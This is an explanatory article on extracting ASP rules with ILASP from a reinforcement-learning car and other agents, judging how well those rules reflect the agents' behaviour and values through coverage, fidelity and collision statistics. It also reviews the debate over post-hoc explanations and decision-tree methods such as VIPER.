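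The car may move slowly in a direction if the goal lies in that direction, at any distance, and a pedestrian is one cell away in the same direction. Suppose the facts are `goal_pos(down, 4)`, `ped_pos(down, 1)` and `ped_pos(left, 1)`. The solver tries each direction for `V1`, finds that only "down" satisfies both conditions, and adds `move_slow(down)` to the facts. The *answer set* contains only the facts and everything the rules derive from them. It can include several actions or none, so the rules don't always settle what the car should do.

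Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner (2016), in *Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, explain that `not x` means "It cannot be shown that x", so the condition holds whenever the solver fails to derive x. In a simulator that lists every pedestrian, if the solver can't derive a pedestrian, there isn't one. On a real road, a camera could miss someone, and a rule with `not ped_pos(down, 1)` in its body would then apply just as it would on an empty street. ASP also has a stricter negation that requires evidence that x is false, but the car's rules don't use it.

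### From recorded drives to examples

People have to choose the vocabulary before rule learning can start. For the car, the *features* are the distance and direction of pedestrians, obstacles and the goal, written as `ped_pos`, `obs_pos` and `goal_pos`. The actions are `move_slow` and `move_fast`, each with a direction, but there is no action for standing still.

The researchers then let the trained car drive about 36,000 times, with random starting positions and pedestrian movements, and recorded the sequences of situations and actions, called *traces*. They translated recorded steps into the chosen vocabulary and turned each step into two examples for the rule learner.

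In the paper's own illustration, the car moves fast downwards. An obstacle is one cell to the left, the goal is two cells down and a pedestrian is three cells down. The two examples are:

- Given `obs_pos(left, 1)`, `goal_pos(down, 2)` and `ped_pos(down, 3)`, the rules should yield `move_fast(down)`.
- Given the same three facts, the rules should not yield `move_slow` in any direction.

Counterexamples are necessary because a learner that saw only the car's actions could satisfy every example with rules that allow every action everywhere. But these counterexamples could be stronger. They penalise rules for recommending the wrong speed, but not for recommending the right speed in the wrong direction, so neither example rules out moving fast to the left, straight at the obstacle.

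### How the learner searches

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is a type of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. Veronese and colleagues used a system called ILASP, which learns ASP rules. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, describe the three things a user has to supply:

- *Background knowledge* is whatever the user already knows, written in ASP. For the car, it contains only the ranges of the variables and atoms.
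- The *mode bias* specifies which atoms may appear in the head and body of a rule. It determines a finite list of candidate rules. The car's list had about 300, each with at most six atoms in its body and four variables.
- The examples specify what the rules should and should not yield.

ILASP then looks for the shortest set of candidate rules that fits the examples. Law and colleagues illustrate this with three coins that land heads, tails, heads on the first flip and heads, heads, tails on the second. From these results, ILASP learns that a coin shows heads if it can't be proved to show tails, and vice versa. After the first flip alone, it would have listed the three results, because the list takes three atoms and the two rules take six. The second flip doesn't fit that list, so the general rules become the shortest solution.

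The first coin came up heads both times, but the learned rules allow it to come up tails. Nothing in the data supports this. ILASP learns it because a rule for all coins is shorter than a rule with an exception. Rules for a car will also cover situations that nobody recorded, and this may be because the rules are shorter that way, not because the data support them. A user who is sure that the first coin never lands on tails can add that as a negative example, and ILASP then learns the exception.

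Often no selection of rules fits every example. *Noisy* examples carry a penalty, and ILASP minimises

score = number of atoms in the rules + total penalty of the examples they fail to cover.

With 300 candidate rules there are 2³⁰⁰ possible selections, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no computer could try them one by one. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) describes how ILASP avoids this by rewriting the learning task as an answer set program whose best answer sets correspond to the best selections of rules. An ordinary solver then finds those answer sets.

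Veronese and colleagues gave ILASP about 4,000 examples and ran a separate search for each action. Learning the rules took about five seconds, while training the car had taken about three hours on the same quad-core computer. Extraction therefore adds almost no time, at least on a grid this small.

### The three rules

These are the rules that ILASP found, with the variables renamed to show what they stand for:

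```
move_fast(Dir) :- goal_pos(Dir, GoalDist); GoalDist > 1; ped_pos(Dir, PedDist); PedDist > 2.   (1)
move_slow(Dir) :- goal_pos(Dir, GoalDist); GoalDist < 2; ped_pos(Dir, PedDist); PedDist > 0.   (2)
move_slow(Dir) :- goal_pos(Dir, GoalDist); GoalDist > 2; not ped_pos(Dir, PedDist); distance(PedDist).   (3)
```

The semicolons mean "and". In plain English:

1. Move fast towards the goal if it is at least two cells away and there is a pedestrian in the same direction, at least three cells away.
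2. Move slowly towards the goal if it is at most one cell away and there is a pedestrian in the same direction, at least one cell away.
3. Move slowly towards the goal if it is at least three cells away and, for at least one distance in that direction, there is no pedestrian at that distance.

Rule 3's pedestrian condition can be satisfied even when there is a pedestrian ahead, because `distance(PedDist)` makes the solver try every allowed distance and a single distance without a pedestrian is enough. Rules 1 and 2 apply only if there is a pedestrian in the direction of the goal.

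In the illustration above, the goal was two cells down and the pedestrian three. Rule 1 applies because 2 > 1 and 3 > 2, so the rules yield `move_fast(down)`, as the car's behaviour requires. Rule 2 fails because 2 is not less than 2, and rule 3 fails because 2 is not greater than 2. The rules yield no slow move, so they cover both examples. If the pedestrian had been one cell closer, none of the rules would have applied.

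Veronese and colleagues conclude that the car learned "to prioritize pedestrians' safety even to the detriment of speed". They acknowledge that rule 2 may look dangerous, since it lets the car advance with a pedestrian close by. They argue that this would be unsafe only if a pedestrian stood on the goal cell, which only the car can enter. They also used the rules to drive the car in place of the original policy, with a slow move as the default when no rule applied.

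The rules could not contain a ranking of values, because every candidate had the form "take this action if these conditions hold". A reader has to infer the ranking from the conditions. ILASP can learn rankings directly. Law and colleagues describe a traveller who chooses between journeys that involve walking and buses. From pairs of journeys in which the traveller's preference is known, ILASP learned three priorities in order: first avoid walking through areas with a high crime rate, then take as few buses as possible, then walk as little as possible. The car's designers had the same kind of dictionary order in mind. To learn such an order for the car, researchers would need examples that compare the route it took with routes it could have taken. They could probably generate these examples in a simulator.

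### What 70 per cent coverage means

The three rules cover about 70 per cent of the examples, but this doesn't mean they predict the car's choice 70 per cent of the time.

An empty set of rules never yields any action, so it fails every example of what the car did but satisfies every example of what the car did not do. Each recorded step produces one example of each kind, so the empty set has a coverage of 50 per cent. The three rules improve on that by 20 percentage points.

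We can also use coverage to roughly estimate *fidelity*, the share of situations in which a surrogate chooses the same action as the original policy. The rules match the car's choice of speed at a given step only if they cover both the "did" and the "did not" example for that step. Average coverage is 70 per cent, so if the rules cover a share x of the "did" examples and a share y of the "did not" examples, x + y = 1.4. The share of steps with both examples covered is then at least x + y − 1, or 40 per cent, and at most 70 per cent. Fidelity for speed should therefore be between 40 and 70 per cent, before counting the default action. It could be lower for speed and direction together, because the examples don't penalise wrong directions.

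Even this range applies only to the steps the researchers used. At two examples per step, the 4,000 examples come from about 2,000 steps, but 36,000 runs must contain far more. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers selected these steps. If they removed duplicates, a situation that arises on every trip counts no more towards the 70 per cent than one that arose once.

ILASP probably left 1,200 examples uncovered because no selection from the 300 candidates could do much better. *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) notes that ILASP must cover any example that has no stated penalty, so the researchers presumably set penalties, though they don't report them. ILASP's preference for short programs is unlikely to explain the gap. If each uncovered example adds at least one point to the total ILASP minimizes, as much as one atom does, then the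 uncovered examples add at least 1,200 points, while the three rules add only about 15. Another rule of the same length would have lowered the total if it covered six more examples. This reasoning might not hold if the penalties were unusual.

### What the features leave out

A rule can use only the features that people put into the vocabulary. If two situations look the same in that vocabulary but the car acts differently in them, no rule can predict both actions correctly.

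For instance, the fact `ped_pos(down, 3)` describes a pedestrian three cells down, whether they are on the pavement or on a crosswalk. A car that slows only for the pedestrian on the crosswalk would be behaving sensibly, but its choices would look like noise to the rule learner. The fact is also the same whichever way the pedestrian is walking. A trained policy takes everyone's exact position on the grid into account, so it can exploit the pedestrians' fixed habits in ways that rules about relative distance can't express.

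The features may also leave a pedestrian's position ambiguous. The paper defines distance along a direction but doesn't explain how to record a pedestrian who is diagonal to the car. Someone three rows down and two columns to the right might count as "three down", "two right", both or neither. A reader therefore can't tell whether the pedestrian in rule 1 has to be in the car's path.

Adding more features makes rules harder to learn because the number of candidate rules grows quickly. If a rule may use up to six of 20 available conditions, there are about 60,000 possible bodies. With 40 conditions, there are about 4.6 million. Law and colleagues noted in 2020 that no version of ILASP scaled to large sets of candidate rules. Other systems also have this problem. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes a robot that learns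 rules with a system called Popper, where a broad vocabulary made learning "difficult, if not impossible". The researchers divided the task into smaller concepts and learned them in order, so that the rules for each concept could use the ones learned before it.

The vocabulary also affects how ethical the rules look. Every candidate rule for the car was about pedestrians, obstacles and the goal, so any rule ILASP selected would look like a consideration that people recognise. The Pong agent had learned a shortcut, which was to follow its opponent's paddle. If the car had learned a similar shortcut that depended on something outside the vocabulary, ILASP would have selected whichever rule about pedestrians or goals best imitated it. The uncovered examples would be the only sign that something was missing, which is a good reason to look at them individually as well as count them.

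### Learning rules while the agent trains

The Verona researchers have since used learned rules mainly to improve agents' performance. In *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs*, Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2025) learned rules from the recorded choices of planning programs with only partial information about their surroundings, then used the rules to guide further planning. The learned rules guided planning better than neural networks did, and about as well as rules handwritten by experts.

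In *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration*, Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025) moved rule learning into training. Their agent plays Pac-Man, collecting food in a maze while ghosts chase it. It trains for 20,000 games in batches of 100. After each batch, the researchers take the best games so far (five on a small map and three on a large one) and turn each step into an example. Each example includes the direction the agent chose and excludes the other three, so it penalises wrong directions, unlike the car's examples. The penalty for failing to match an example is the reward from that game, so rules are penalised more for missing examples from better games.

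A faster learner called FastLAS then searches 226 candidate rules. During the next batch, the agent favours moves that follow from the learned rules in the 5 per cent of cases where it would otherwise move at random. It can still try any other move, which preserves the usual guarantee that this kind of training eventually finds the best policy.

On the small map, the agent's first game was enough to produce one rule: move towards food that is at most one cell away. The final set added only one more rule, to move towards a power capsule at most one cell away. On the large map there were four final rules, including one about ghosts:

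`move(Dir) :- ghost_dist_geq(Dir,Dist,4).`

Like rule 1 for the car, this rule requires a ghost to be in the direction it allows, at a distance of four or more. The researchers instead read it as allowing a direction if any ghosts there are far enough away.

The rules stabilized within the first 70 of the 200 batches, except in one run on the large map that kept adding and dropping a nearly redundant rule. On the large map, the agent collected about twice as much reward as one trained without rules. Training with rules took longer, at 25.8 seconds per batch instead of 20.1 on the large map and 7.5 instead of 4.8 on the small map.

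This is good evidence that the rules help training, but weaker evidence that they explain the agent. The researchers measured whether the rules stopped changing, but not how often the rules matched the agent's choices. The rules also come from the agent's best games, so they describe how it plays when it does well. The small map's final rules contain no condition about ghosts, even though losing to a ghost carries the largest penalty in the game, 500 points. Someone checking a car's values would also want examples from its worst trips.

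Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use rules from small grids to speed up the training of neural networks on larger ones. They allow for the possibility that the list of features is incomplete or the rules are wrong by including a setting for how far to trust the rules and reducing the rules' influence as training goes on. This is a sensible way to treat rules of uncertain quality, but it is possible only because the network makes the final decisions. A person who reads the rules as an explanation needs to know how accurate they are.

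### Measuring how well the rules fit

In work dated July 2026, the Verona group proposed several measures for rules extracted with ILASP. In one of the test tasks, a simulated car has to cross an intersection among other vehicles and can speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It receives rewards for going fast and for arriving, and a penalty of 5 for a collision. The features include each vehicle's distance, whether it is crossing, and whether it is in the same lane. According to the extracted rules, the car adjusts its speed mainly to the distance of crossing vehicles and accelerates only when no vehicle is in the way.

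The main measure is the *activation rate*. For a given action, it is

(steps where the agent took the action and the rules yield it) ÷ (all steps where the agent took the action).

At the intersection, the rate was high for speeding up and slowing down, and lower for holding speed. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the many unrelated circumstances in which a car holds its speed, which a few rules can't capture. Separate rates for each action are more informative than a single coverage figure because they show which part of the behaviour the rules fail to explain. The same breakdown could have shown whether the 2023 study's rules were better at predicting fast moves or slow ones.

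Activation rate isn't the same as fidelity. A rule without conditions yields its action in every situation, so it would have an activation rate of 100 per cent and explain nothing. The examples discourage such rules because each one excludes all the actions the agent didn't take, but the activation rate doesn't penalise them. It would be safer to also report how often the rules recommend actions the agent didn't take.

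The most sobering numbers come from a simulated warehouse where two robots fetch shelves. The researchers trained the robots ten times and extracted rules at different points in training. One of the final rules was:

`forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).`

Under one extracted rule, a robot that is carrying nothing should go forward if a shelf awaiting delivery is at most one cell to the north. Rules like this are readable and apparently meaningful, as the researchers say. But the activation rate for the full set started at about 8 per cent and peaked at just under 30 per cent, so even at the end of training the rules did not yield most of the robots' actions. Evidently, rules can look sensible and still miss most of what an agent does, and reading them would not reveal this.

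The rules did best on loading a shelf, which has one clear purpose, and worse on movement. The researchers suggest that this is because movements are interchangeable, as three left turns have the same effect as one right turn. The vocabulary may also contribute, because it has no feature for which way a robot is facing. Unless "north" means "straight ahead", the rules can't express whether going forward would take the robot towards the shelf.

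Another test shows which features the rules depend on. The researchers randomly swapped values within one feature, for example changing "carrying the right shelf" to "carrying the wrong shelf", and recalculated the activation rate. In the warehouse, the rate fell most when they swapped values for what the robot was carrying or where the shelves were, and least when they swapped the other robot's position. The same test could show how much the driving rules depend on where the pedestrians are, which matters more for judging the car's values than how often the word "pedestrian" appears in the rules.

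The group also measures how much two sets of rules differ in the actions they yield. For each situation, it divides the number of actions that both sets yield by the number that at least one yields, and subtracts the result from 1. In a game where two agents cooperate to guard a location from a third, the cooperating agents' rules differed from each other almost as much as from their opponent's. The cooperating agents had trained for the same task but had probably divided the work. The rules also kept changing after the agents' rewards had levelled off.

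Rules learned in the small warehouse fitted the robots' behaviour less well in larger ones, although the rules for loading still fitted well. The fit of a car's rules would therefore need to be measured again whenever the car moves to new streets. The agents were not given an explicit order of values in any of the three tasks, so the new measures have not yet been used to test whether extracted rules can recover one.

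## What do the extracted rules reveal about the agent's values, and what do they miss?

Someone deciding whether to approve the car from the 2023 study would want to check whether its three rules put pedestrians first, by working out which moves the rules yield in particular situations. The reading below applies standard ASP semantics to the rules as printed. It is not the researchers' own, and details of the encoding that the study leaves open could change it.

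### The rules in particular situations

Distances in the table are in cells, measured along the direction from the car to the goal. A slow move presumably covers one cell and a fast move two, as in the workshop paper.

| In the direction of the goal | Rules that apply | Moves the rules yield |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at 5, nothing else | 3 | slow |
| Goal at 5, pedestrian at 4 | 1 and 3 | fast, slow |
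| Goal at 5, pedestrian at 1 | 3 | slow |
| Goal at 5, pedestrians at 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 | fast, slow |
| Goal at 5, obstacle at 1 | 3 | slow |
| Goal at 2, pedestrian at 3 | 1 | fast |
| Goal at 2, nothing else | none | none (the default is slow) |

Taken literally, the rules never produce a fast move on an empty road, because rule 1 requires a pedestrian ahead.

Rule 3 amounts to "move slowly towards the goal if it is at least three cells away", even with a pedestrian directly in front of the car. Its condition `not ped_pos` seems to protect pedestrians, but one free distance is enough to satisfy it, and with only two pedestrians on the grid, there is always one if the range has more than two distances. Veronese and colleagues' defence of rule 2 doesn't cover rule 3, because here the next cell isn't the goal. To protect pedestrians as most readers would expect, the rule would need `not`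 in front of a separate atom for "there is a pedestrian at some distance in this direction". The vocabulary, as the paper describes it, had no such atom.

Rule 1 has a similar gap. It checks that some pedestrian is at least three cells away, but not that the nearest one is. If one pedestrian is four cells ahead and another is in the next cell, the rule still produces a fast move.

Rule 3 applies whenever the goal is three or more cells away, so at that range the rules never yield a fast move without a slow one. An ASP program can have several answer sets, and an atom may belong to all of them or only to some, as *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) explains. These three rules always produce exactly one answer set, so "fast, slow" means that it contains both moves. Something outside the rules has to choose between them, and the study doesn't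 specify what. In a straight line to the goal, the rules yield a fast move alone only if the goal is exactly two cells away and the pedestrian is beyond it, as in the study's illustration.

No rule mentions obstacles, although the vocabulary included them and passengers' safety ranked second of the three values. A car that followed rule 3 would drive slowly straight into an obstacle in the next cell. Obstacles may be missing from the rules because the counterexamples penalised only the wrong speed, while a car mostly avoids an obstacle by changing direction to go round it.

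Some of these problems might disappear under a different encoding. If the researchers recorded an absent pedestrian as a very distant one, rule 1 would allow fast driving on an empty road. If they recorded only the nearest pedestrian in each direction, the case with two pedestrians wouldn't arise. Rule 3 is harder to defend, since its condition holds under either encoding.

The rules give conditions for a move, not a ranking of values, so they are weak evidence that the car puts pedestrians first. A reader who knew nothing about the training might well conclude, on equally weak grounds, that the car cares most about reaching its destination, the value its designers ranked last. Every rule requires the goal to lie in the direction of travel, while one threshold in rule 1 depends on how near a pedestrian is and no condition concerns the passenger.

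Waiting is often the simplest way to protect a pedestrian. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' car could stop. If the 2023 car could also stop, its rules could not represent that action.

### How the rule agent drove

Veronese and colleagues used the rules to drive the car in 1,000 random scenarios and compared the results with the original agent's. The percentages in the last column, which the paper prints in brackets, appear to be the share of the rule agent's collisions that happened when no rule applied and the car made its default move.

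| Average per trip | Original agent | Rule agent | Share on default moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.325 | 4.175 | not given |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0.0 | 0.33 | 79% |

The researchers conclude that the rule agent performed slightly better, because it took fewer steps and hit fewer pedestrians, "neglecting the default action". Neglecting that action doesn't make the comparison fairer, because the car still needs an action when no rule applies, and the original agent's figures include those situations.

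The difference in pedestrian collisions is 7 per 1,000 trips. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.406 for the original and 0.25 for the rule agent. If each drove 1,000 independent trips, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.406²/1000 + 0.25²/1000) ≈ 0.015.

The observed difference of 0.007 is less than half of its standard error. Two equally dangerous agents would differ by at least this much in almost two out of three such comparisons. Each agent would have to drive more than 18,000 trips for a difference of this size to reach two standard errors.

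The standard deviations also suggest that the original agent's collisions were concentrated in fewer trips. If every trip has either one collision or none, an average of 0.07 implies a standard deviation of about 0.255. The rule agent's figures match this, so it hit somebody on about 7 per cent of its trips. The original agent's standard deviation of 0.406 is too large for that, so some of its trips must have included more than one collision. It therefore hit somebody on fewer than 7.7 per cent of its trips, possibly as few as 3.5 per cent, and may have been the safer of the two by that measure.

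The original agent hit no obstacles, while the rule agent averaged one collision every three trips, a difference too large to be due to chance. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.28, which can't be right if these are whole-number counts for each trip, because an average of 0.33 then requires at least 0.47. Even with 0.47, the difference is about 22 standard errors. Default moves explain only some of the collisions. If 79 per cent happened on default moves, about 70 per 1,000 trips happened while the car was following a learned rule.

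The original policy reliably avoided obstacles, but the extracted rules don't reproduce that behaviour. Anyone who judged the policy by those rules would wrongly conclude that it shares this fault. The lack of detours may also explain why the rule agent took 1.15 fewer steps per trip, though the study doesn't test this.

It's not obvious which agent is more ethical under the study's own order of values. Applied strictly to the printed averages, that order favors the rule agent, because its pedestrian figure is lower (0.07 against 0.077), and ignores the fact that it hits an obstacle every three trips. If the pedestrian figures count as a tie, which seems right statistically, the obstacle collisions decide the comparison and the original agent wins easily.

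### What fidelity measures

The fidelity of a surrogate to its original has a formula that *Fairwashing* (2019) credits to Craven and Shavlik's work from 1996:

fidelity = (situations in X where both give the same output) ÷ (all situations in X).

X is the set of situations the researchers choose for the comparison, and the result depends heavily on it. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) weights each situation by how often the original policy reaches it. This makes sense for describing typical behaviour, but it means that situations the policy almost never reaches have almost no effect on the result. A pedestrian stepping out at the last moment may be one of these situations.

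Fidelity answers only one of three questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Do the rules match the policy?** For the 2023 car, they match its choice of speed in roughly 40 to 70 per cent of the sampled steps, going by the earlier estimate from coverage. They don't reproduce its avoidance of obstacles.
- **Does the policy match the values?** It does for obstacles. For pedestrians it's unclear, because the original agent averaged 0.077 collisions per trip, while the ethical policy in the workshop paper had none. Some random starting positions may have made a collision unavoidable, or training may not have found the best policy.
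- **Do the rules match the values?** They don't for obstacles, and for pedestrians the answer depends on the encoding.

Evaluators who want to know whether the policy matches the values can read the rules extracted from it, but what they find applies to the policy only where the two agree. If the rules violate a value in a share r of situations and disagree with the policy in a share d, the policy's share of violations could be anywhere from r − d to r + d. For example, if the rules never endanger a pedestrian and have a fidelity of 95 per cent, the policy could still endanger a pedestrian in up to 5 per cent of situations, and those might be all the situations in which a pedestrian is close.

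### Better driving is not better explanation

If the rule agent really had hit fewer pedestrians than the original agent, it would have been a better driver, but that would not have made it a better explanation of the original's decisions. Two policies that always choose the same action drive identically, so any real improvement has to come from situations where the two agents choose different actions.

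In arcade games, a surrogate's performance is not a reliable measure of its fidelity to the original agent. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a decision tree that outscored the original agent with a fidelity of only 54.7 per cent, and another surrogate that played badly despite a fidelity of 82.9 per cent. *ReShap* (2026) avoids confusing the two by reporting action agreement separately from the reward that each surrogate collects.

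Garrido-Merchán deliberately gives up some fidelity to the network to get better rules. The method learns an ordered list of rules from a trained neural network, then edits the list and keeps an edit only if it increases the reward. One test was a small puzzle in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. When the network had only limited training, the edited rules outscored it in all 15 runs. This is useful for getting a good program, but the edited rules partly describe what the network should have done rather than what it did.

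Garrido-Merchán's list also ends with a default action, but that default is the action the network chose most often in the situations the other rules don't cover, so it roughly describes the network. The 2023 study gives no such basis for the car's default. That default may have made the rules less accurate as a description of the agent, as well as worse at driving the car.

Nor does high fidelity guarantee similar performance. Garrido-Merchán proves that replacing the original with the surrogate loses at most

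2Rε/(1 − γ)²

in total reward. Here R is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step, ε is the rate of disagreement, and γ is the factor by which rewards lose weight with each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the totals of any two policies can differ by at most 200R. The bound exceeds 200R once ε is above 1 per cent, so a surrogate with 98 per cent fidelity has no useful guarantee. A sharper calculation takes into account what each disagreement costs, and on the key-and-door puzzle it was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. Evaluators could do something similar for each value separately, so that a disagreement that leads to a collision counts for more than one that changes the route slightly.

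A rule agent that outperforms the agent it was extracted from can still help testers find faults. *ORCAID* (2026) describes a method in which rules override a policy's decisions in selected situations. If the total reward goes up, the policy has a weakness in those situations.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument against post hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If an explanation matched a model completely, people could use it in place of the model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the rest, and a reader who can't tell which cases are wrong can't rely on the explanation or use it as a reason to rely on the model.

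Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS might use only those. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly. She reports that one such model, with three rules about age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

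The car's rules illustrate Rudin's argument well. If they drove as well as the original policy, they could replace it. Because they hit obstacles, they can neither replace it nor fully explain it. But Rudin's claim that readable models are usually just as accurate rests mainly on data with a modest number of meaningful features. Driving from camera images may be different, although she argues that some forms of readability don't reduce accuracy in computer vision either.

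The best reply is that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. They also cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when a program highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its output. People also rely on human experts, whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that scientific models are also simplifications, and remain valuable "when properly bounded and validated".

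The car's rules don't meet that condition. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows roughly how large the error is and when it starts to matter. Nobody has published that kind of information about the 30 per cent of examples that the car's rules don't cover. The radiologists could also look at the X-ray themselves and overrule the program, but someone reading the car's rules has to run the policy to check them. Hatherley and colleagues are probably right that imperfect explanations can help, but for a driving policy the rules are mostly useful for predicting what the car will do and then testing those predictions.

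Rules for a whole policy are at least suited to studying an agent's values, because they predict what the agent will do in other situations, and further traces can show that they're wrong. By contrast, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation of a single decision reveals nothing about the underlying model unless one can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable.

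### Misleading explanations with high fidelity

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, show that extracting rules with higher fidelity isn't enough to solve these problems. They asked 47 law students which facts a program for bail decisions should use. The students' top choices were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and they wanted the program to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a readable program that did the opposite, along with three explanations that agreed with it in 97 to 99 per cent of cases.

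Forty-one of the students saw either the program or one of the explanations, and had to decide whether they trusted the underlying model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1 per cent of those who saw the program trusted the model, as did 10 per cent of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender as well as the two facts the students preferred. Trust rose to 70 per cent for an explanation with none of these four features, and to 88 per cent for one with only the two preferred facts. Each group had only about ten students, but a difference between 9 and 88 per cent is still very unlikely to be chance. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

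This can happen even with perfect fidelity. If two features always have the same value, a model can use one while its explanation uses the other, and their outputs will never differ.

Lakkaraju and Bastani produced the misleading explanations by barring race and gender from the rules' conditions. The limited vocabulary of the car's rules could have a similar effect unintentionally. If the policy had learned to slow down at certain cells, whether or not anyone was there, rules that can't refer to the car's position could make the car appear to be slowing down for people.

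One remedy is to let readers ask questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students request explanations for particular groups of defendants, and only one trusted the program. Six people is a very small sample, but the approach makes sense because readers, rather than the writer of the explanation, choose what it shows.

Another check is to compare fidelity across groups of cases. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large gaps can be a sign of manipulation, though any imperfect surrogate will have some gaps. Overall fidelity is a poor safeguard. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), explanations that made a model look fairer than it was kept their high fidelity for people outside the original data, and even for other models. The paper suggests that their fidelity might still be low for specific groups. For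 a car, the groups would be types of situation, such as those with a pedestrian within two cells or an obstacle in the next cell. A simulator could generate thousands of cases of each type.

How much of this applies depends on who is explaining. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) limits its criticism to cases where the explainer and the reader have opposing interests. University researchers describing a toy car have no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but a manufacturer defending its car after a crash would, and it could choose the most flattering of many surrogates with similar fidelity.

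### What to report with extracted rules

The 2023 paper is short and describes its validation as preliminary, so it's not surprising that it leaves a lot out. But anyone who wants to use extracted rules as evidence about a driving agent's values should report at least the following:

- The complete encoding, including how it represents an absent pedestrian and which of the agent's actions (such as stopping) it can't express.
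- How often the rules yield no move or several moves, and what decides in those cases.
- Fidelity on traces that the rule learner didn't use. This should include a separate figure for each action, as in the activation rates that Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, and the rate at which the rules yield moves that the agent didn't make.
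- The score of a trivial surrogate for comparison. On the 2023 examples, one rule that always allowed slow moves in every direction would have a coverage equal to the share of slow moves in the sample. If the car moved slowly 60 per cent of the time, the three rules' 70 per cent would be much less impressive.
- Fidelity in situations where the values conflict, with the number of situations tested.
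- Which rules bear on each value. If none do, the report should state whether the original policy protects that value anyway.
- The rule agent's driving record, as a separate result from fidelity, with the number of trips and the margin of error.
- Any predictions from the rules that someone has tested on the original agent. For instance, one could put the goal five cells ahead of the 2023 car and a pedestrian in the next cell. Rule 3 allows the car to drive on, and a single run would show whether the original agent does.

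## What other ways are there to extract rules from driving agents, and can the rules be verified?

The three rules for the 2023 car came from recordings of the original agent. It never hit an obstacle, so the recordings contained few examples of it recovering from dangerous situations. Once the rules controlled the car, they could take it into situations that the recordings barely covered. Any policy copied from recordings has this problem, whatever form the copy takes. The best-known method for copying a policy into a decision tree was designed to address it.

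### Copying a policy into a tree

A decision tree for driving might check whether the car is more than 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre. Each path through the tree's questions is an if-then rule that ends in an action, and exactly one path applies in any situation. The rules for the 2023 car, however, sometimes gave two actions or none.

The obvious way to copy a policy is to record its choices and fit a tree to them, but the tree's small errors can build up. Suppose the tree steers slightly too little in a bend and ends up half a metre from the centre of the lane. The original agent never strayed that far, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The tree's next choice is therefore unreliable, and it strays further, into situations even less like the recorded ones. Because of this *drift*, a copy that is right almost all the time can still end up off the road.

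In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to steer a simulated car along a curving lane, then copied it into decision trees. The network scored 478. A tree fitted to its recorded choices scored −359, while a tree copied with DAgger, a method that collects better data, scored 395. The first tree had 256 leaves (end points) and the second only 16, so the first didn't do worse because it was too small.

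DAgger first trains a tree on the original agent's own driving. The tree then drives, and in every situation it gets into, the original agent supplies the action it would have taken. DAgger adds these actions to the earlier data, trains a new tree on all of it, and repeats the process. If a tree drifts half a metre off centre, the data for the next tree will include what the original agent would have done there.

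VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, adds a second idea to DAgger. An ordinary tree learner counts every wrong copy equally, although some mistakes hardly matter and others cause a crash. VIPER gives each situation the weight

weight = (value of the best action) − (value of the worst action),

where an action's value is the total reward the original agent expects after taking it. It then draws training examples in proportion to these weights, so that the tree learner sees costly situations more often. VIPER repeats this in each round and keeps the tree that performs best.

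"Costly" here means costly according to the reward the agent learned from, which is not always what people would call costly. The grid car from the ethical-embedding work, for example, may have trained with a penalty of 7.5 for hitting a bump, 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for wasting a step. VIPER would then train the tree on situations where the wrong move hits a pedestrian about five times as often as on those where it wastes a step, which is what we want, but it would use situations where the wrong move hits a bump even more often. To check the order of an agent's values, someone extracting a tree could replace the agent's reward in this formula with the reward for safety alone, at least if the agent's designers kept the rewards for different values separate.

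*ORCAID* points out that VIPER works only with policies that supply action values, and that its trees tend to be large because each question tests only one feature.

### Trees that learn to drive directly

A tree trained to copy a driving agent can copy it incorrectly, so Paleja and colleagues also trained trees to drive directly with reinforcement learning. This is difficult because reinforcement learning improves a neural network by adjusting its numbers in small steps, and a tree's yes-or-no questions can't be adjusted that way.

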